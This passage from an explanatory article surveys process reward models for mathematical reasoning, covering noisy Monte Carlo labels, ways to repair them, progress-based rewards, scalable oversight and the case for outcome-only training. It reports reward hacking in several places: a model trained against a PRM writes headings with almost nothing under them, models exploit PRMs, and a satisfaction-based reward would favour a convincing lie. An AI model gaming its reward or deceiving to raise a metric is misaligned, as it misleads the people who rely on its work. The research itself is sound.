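To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. For its released PRM, the Qwen team filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, finally beating majority voting. The judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when used to find the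 errors directly, so the PRM was not simply copying it.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better for OmegaPRM, on a small test set.

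### Repairing the labels

One reply to the criticism is that better processing can remove much of the noise. Ding and colleagues do this without a larger judge. They first measure how often the completer solves each question from scratch and keep only the questions it solves often. For steps close to the first detected error, they divide the success rate after the step by the success rate from scratch, capping the result at 1. Unlike an ordinary soft label, this ratio accounts for the question's difficulty. If the completer solves a question 80% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a step, the label is 0.5.

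Their PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, ahead of the 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is much less informative because 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model when prompted to find errors.

Xie and colleagues deal with the two errors separately. A small language model reads the successful rollouts and discounts any that corrected the step in question, which removes some of the false passes. They then retrain the PRM several times, replacing the old label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ enough. F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the first repair and to 57.4 with both. In one of their examples, the original PRM gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, and the repaired one gave 36. The first repair still left plenty of noise. With the 7-billion-parameter judge they used for the training data, agreement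 with PRM800K rose only to 67–69%.

Both methods edge past human labels on average, but the breakdown by problem set is less flattering:

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo, repaired by Ding and colleagues | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
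| Monte Carlo, repaired by Xie and colleagues | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| Monte Carlo, filtered with Qwen's 72B judge | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

The two repairs lead overall mainly because of their GSM8K scores. On the olympiad-level sets, human labels still match or beat them, even though PRM800K contains no such problems. Only the version filtered with a large judge is clearly better than human labels on every set. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for this test.

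*Athena* keeps only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree. In the test on 50 questions, 94.1% of these labels matched the human ones. The filter can't remove a wrong label when both completers recover from a false step or both fail after a sound one, and it may mostly keep easy steps. With 5,000 training samples, using filtered labels instead of randomly chosen ones raised best-of-8 accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with images, only from 73.1% to 74.1%. The main benefit was the saving in computing time, since 5,000 filtered samples did almost as well as 300,000 unfiltered ones and took about a forty-fifth of the time to produce.

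One audit suggests that Monte Carlo labels can be fairly accurate outside mathematics. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write tests that expose bugs in programs. Human reviewers checked 450 step labels in a held-out set and corrected 46, or about 10%. For the training data, Gan and colleagues had kept only solutions on which rollouts and a model judge agreed at every step. They don't state whether the audited labels had passed the same filter, so the 10% may not apply to raw Monte Carlo labels. The reviewers also started from the existing labels, so they may have missed some mistakes.

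*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses sampling noise. If the true success rate after a step is 50%, 16 rollouts will often produce anywhere from 6 to 10 successes, and ordinary PRM training would treat 0.38 or 0.62 as exact. The paper's PRM instead predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which describe a Beta distribution over the true rate. Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes. The distribution's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so at μ = 0.5 it is 0.25 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 99.

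This, combined with a selection rule that penalizes uncertain steps, raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on the underlying model. Error detection hardly changed. That makes sense, because Li and colleagues explicitly aim to estimate the completer's success rate, and a more precise estimate of that rate still doesn't measure whether a step is correct.

### Future success as the target

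The other reply is that predicting success is the right goal for some purposes. In *Rewarding Progress*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue that a process reward should measure progress, which they define as the change in the chance of a correct final answer. They measure this with a separate model, called the prover. If V(*s*) is the prover's chance of success from the partial solution *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is its chance after the next step *a*, then the progress made by that step is

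A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

This handles both earlier examples better. If the prover's chance was 10% before the sound step and is still 10% after it, progress is zero, so the step isn't penalized for the difficulty of the problem. If the false step cuts the chance from 60% to 20%, progress is −0.4, although the step's hard label would probably still be positive. But progress is a difference between two estimates, and small differences are hard to measure with few rollouts.

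A prover that can recover from any mistake is unsuitable for judging steps, as is one that always fails, because its success rate hardly changes whether a step is good or bad. The prover also has to differ from the model being improved, because that model's own chances of success add little to what the outcome reward already teaches. It need not be stronger, and Setlur and colleagues found that a weak prover can substantially improve a stronger model.

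They trained PRMs to predict progress and compared them with ORMs. Search with the progress-based PRMs was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by more than 6%, and the model needed five to six times fewer samples. These gains are substantial, but they were measured on final answers and against outcome supervision, not human step labels.

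Measuring progress therefore suits search and reinforcement learning, where the aim is to reach a right answer and training problems come with reference answers. It is less suitable for checking an argument. For example, the false step in the mask problem would probably count as progress.

Even in reinforcement learning, using a PRM's score as a reward can be risky without a check on the result. Gan and colleagues label a step as good if the success rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it. When they rewarded every attempt with the resulting PRM's score, the model learned to write the required headings with almost nothing under them. Of the tests it wrote, 23.3% both exposed the bug and gave the correct output, compared with 25.2% when they used no PRM. The figure rose to 27.7% when they added the PRM's score only for tests that passed both checks.

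## Overseeing reasoning when no answer is known

OpenAI's labelers could see the reference answer while they worked, and rollouts can't label steps without one. But people also want AI to do work that has no reference answer, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead or proving theorems that nobody has proved. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. Process supervision is a natural candidate, because someone who can't judge a conclusion may still be able to judge the steps that lead to it.

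### The safety argument

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate, because it directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people endorse. Outcome supervision rewards good results as a proxy for good behavior. In the worst case, a model learns to get those results without behaving well. Lightman and colleagues also expect process supervision to produce reasoning that people can follow more easily.

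Safety methods sometimes make a model less capable. This loss is called an alignment tax, and it may lead developers under commercial pressure to reject the methods. OpenAI's PRM chose right answers more often than its ORM, so Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, adds that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

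The experiments support the claim about performance much better than the claim about safety. OpenAI did not train a model with step rewards, so it could not observe whether such a model would exploit its feedback less.

The safety argument goes back to *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun from the nonprofit research lab Ought. It defines process-based systems as ones built from parts that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. One of its examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the components, although nobody had launched one before.

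Another example is an AI adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns and favors decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. AI tools help the supervisor examine those decisions. Ought expected the process-based approach to work on long-term tasks for which outcome data are scarce or impossible to get, and to leave no outcome measure for the system to game.

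Both benefits depend on breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or assess each one. Ought also allowed for "human-like" feedback, which could come from a model that imitates human judgment. It conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure, and that machine learning has mostly moved toward such training.

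### Do Monte Carlo labels inherit the argument?

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM mostly don't address how to oversee reasoning when no answer is known. They label a step in hindsight, by whether solutions continued from it reach the known answer. Neither a person nor a model imitating one assesses the reasoning itself. Under Ought's distinction between process and outcome supervision, both methods provide outcome supervision one step at a time.

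How much this matters for safety depends on the outcome measure. A reference answer in mathematics is hard to game. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to gaming because they rely on a check against the truth. If the measure were customer satisfaction instead, rollouts would give high labels to any step that tended to raise satisfaction, including a convincing lie, so splitting the reward into steps would not remove the incentive to deceive.

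Monte Carlo labels also lose process supervision's other benefit, the ability to oversee reasoning when no answer is known, because rollouts can't label a problem without a reference answer. The abstract of the OmegaPRM paper describes a process without "any human intervention or supervision", but Luo and colleagues write in their limitations section that human supervision is still necessary because each question needs a reference answer. This restricts the method to tasks that have one, and they leave open-ended tasks to future work.

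OmegaPRM still saves a lot of human work, but only on problems that somebody has already solved. It needed just the reference answers that came with the MATH dataset, while PRM800K took about 800,000 human judgments.

How well a PRM trained on solved problems works on unsolved ones depends on how well its judgments transfer. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested transfer to a different subject, using models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia several times. It evaluated VersaPRM, which covers several subjects, and Qwen's released mathematics PRM, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels filtered by a model judge. In best-of-N, both did worse as N grew and often fell below majority voting. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs rewarding coherent reasoning without checking it against the retrieved documents.

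Transfer to harder problems in the same subject may be easier, but in the Qwen comparison, the PRM trained on human labels performed much better on olympiad problems than the one trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels.

### What the other substitutes take from people

Researchers now seldom collect human step labels from scratch. In its chart of data sources, the survey, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, lists only PRM800K under human annotation, against 15 works under automated supervision and nine under semi-automated approaches. The chart is selective (it omits DeepMind's human labels from 2022), but the imbalance is clear. The substitutes still need different kinds of human work:

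| Source of the step judgment | What people still provide |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | A reference answer for every question |
| General model acting as a judge | Marking instructions, and expert-marked solutions to test the judge |
| PRM that writes out its checks | Some human step labels, or reference answers for rollouts |
| Step rewards extracted from an ORM | A reference answer for every question |
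| Planning problem with a rule checker | The rules and the goal |
| Formal proof checker | A correct statement of the problem in a formal language |

A model judge can work without a reference answer, and it can be very good at finding errors. In the survey's table of ProcessBench results, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, has an average F1 score of 87.9, compared with 76.0 for the best PRM. These scores could be calculated only because experts had marked the solutions. Experts can't measure a judge's accuracy this way when the reasoning is too hard for them.

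The survey also warns of an echo chamber. A judge and the model it supervises may have learned from similar data and share misconceptions, which training would then reinforce. The survey suggests using a panel of different models to look for faults, and having people supervise the tools rather than mark the steps.

*PRO-Step* audits a model judge. Kim and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, label 109,664 steps as good or bad. They gave it the correct final answer, so this judge used reference answers too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then labeled 500 further steps by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91% of the steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82), 77% of the searches (κ = 0.52) and only 56% of the steps that contained reasoning alone (κ = 0.12).

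Kim and colleagues attribute the last figure to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds something useful. The figure comes from only 50 steps, of a type that makes up 0.5% of their training data. It also measures agreement between two models, so it doesn't show which of them was wrong. In a separate check, the researchers marked 50 whole solutions themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, but they give no breakdown by type. Still, the pattern raises a concern for scalable oversight, because the judges agreed most often when they had an answer to compare and barely more often than chance when they had to assess the reasoning by itself.

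Some PRMs write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, so a person can read the reasons. GenPRM (2025) can also run code as part of its check, but its training labels start from rollouts, so they need reference answers. ThinkPRM (2025) learned from written checks whose verdicts matched human labels. It needed only about 1% of the labels in PRM800K, but still relied on human judgments to select the checks it learned from.

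*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), by Yuan, Li and colleagues, gets step rewards out of an ORM. The method trains a language model π to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and defines the score of a solution *y* by comparing π with a fixed reference model:

r(*y*) = β log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)].

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum and each step has its own share of the score. With β = 1, a step to which π gives probability 0.2 and the reference model 0.1 contributes log 2, or about 0.69. If π gives it 0.05 instead, it contributes −0.69. No one has to label steps, but the only training signal is whether the final answers were right, so these step rewards have the same limitation as Monte Carlo labels.

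Other researchers choose problems whose steps a program can check. Pisano and Navigli (2026) use planning problems, where explicit rules determine whether a step is allowed. FOVER (2025), according to the survey, obtains accurate step labels from formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle. If a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean accepts a proof, that proof is guaranteed to establish the formal statement. This is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion, and it needs no reference answer. People still have to check that the formal statement matches their intended question, and much of what they want to oversee, such as a policy forecast, is very hard to formalize.

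### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and grade proofs in ordinary language without reference solutions. The grader, or verifier, gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. It gives one score to the whole proof, so it is not a PRM. But it must first write an analysis of the key steps, which makes the score depend on the reasoning instead of a final answer.

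At the start, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematical experts score a random sample of the proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's score and *s*′ was the verifier's.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if the error it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had the experts score some of the verifier's analyses too, and used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the proof's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise in quality was measured by the meta-verifier, so it is weaker evidence than new expert scores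 would be.

The model that writes the proofs also grades them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which depends on how close the self-grade is to the verifier's and how well the analysis supports it. If the verifier scores a proof 0.5 and the model gives it the same grade, the model can earn up to 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the model grades that proof as perfect, it can earn at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. When a proof is worthless, the model can still earn up to 0.24 by grading it as worthless, but it earns nothing if it grades the proof as perfect.

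As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues automated the labels, relying on the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and an analysis that reports a problem counts only if most meta-verifications confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score found, that score becomes the label. If no analysis produces a confirmed problem, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

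The label of 1 is the most vulnerable, because it depends on failing to find an error. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a certain mistake, and the analyses are independent, 64 of them will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model cannot recognize the mistake at all, 64 analyses are no better than one. The proof writer starts from the verifier's parameters, so it is quite plausible that both fail to recognize the same mistakes.

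The final results do have outside support, because experts graded the best proofs. By their grading, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. But these experts could recognize a correct proof, so the results don't establish how the verifier would perform on mathematics they couldn't judge.

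### The case for training on outcomes alone

Many developers have concluded that they don't need step labels. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gives three reasons for deciding against PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human ones don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more resources. DeepSeek accepts that PRMs can help to rank solutions or guide a search, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

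DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO effectively assigns step rewards whenever solutions in a group begin with the same text, even though it appears to treat every token of a solution alike.

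Suppose three of six solutions share an opening, and one of those three reaches the right answer, as do two of the other three. The average reward is 0.5 for the whole group and 0.33 for the solutions with the shared opening, so on balance, training makes that opening less likely. A soft Monte Carlo label for the opening would also be 0.33 if those three solutions were its rollouts.

The proof assumes that training updates the model once per batch and averages the loss over tokens. It matters little in practice unless solutions often overlap, which they did when Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six solutions. Only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, and the shared portion grew during training.

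Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in GRPO. The more solutions share an opening, the more strongly GRPO pushes that opening's probability up or down. In the example, it suppresses the opening of the one right solution three times over. Dividing the push by the number of solutions that share the text raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. Results for a smaller Llama model were mixed. They conclude that developers can exploit these hidden step rewards instead of using a separate PRM. That is a good argument against using a PRM to supply more Monte Carlo estimates, but it doesn't apply to human labels, which can reject a false step that leads to the right answer.

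*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (October 2025) adds evidence from outside mathematics by comparing PRMs and ORMs across 14 subjects. Among reward models that only output a score, the two kinds performed about equally well. Among those that write out their reasoning first, the ORM was the most reliable of all and the PRM was not competitive. The paper attributes the PRM's poor results to noisy labels from model judges and to errors that accumulate over long solutions. For example, if a PRM correctly passes each sound step 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass all 50 steps of a sound solution only 36% of the time.

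The main reply is that these comparisons mostly count correct final answers, which don't show that the reasoning is sound. In DeepSeek's own later work, Shao and colleagues call final-answer rewards an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, and report that models trained on them still often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones.

To measure the problem, Kim and colleagues trained two models from the same search trees, choosing the preferred steps by final answers alone for one and adding a PRM's judgments for the other. Of the first model's solutions that reached the correct answer, 40.3% contained a flawed intermediate step, compared with 26.8% of the second's. The second model also got slightly more answers right, 474 against 447 out of 1,500. The PRM was trained on labels from QwQ-32B, which also identified the flawed steps, so the comparison of flaws probably favors the second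 model.

Another result from the same test complicates the reply. ReasonRAG, a rival system that scores its steps against the final answer, had flawed steps in only 21.6% of its correct solutions. It answered fewer questions correctly (430), and its difference from the PRM-trained model was not statistically significant. Still, it did no worse on flawed steps than that model, even without an independent judgment of its steps.
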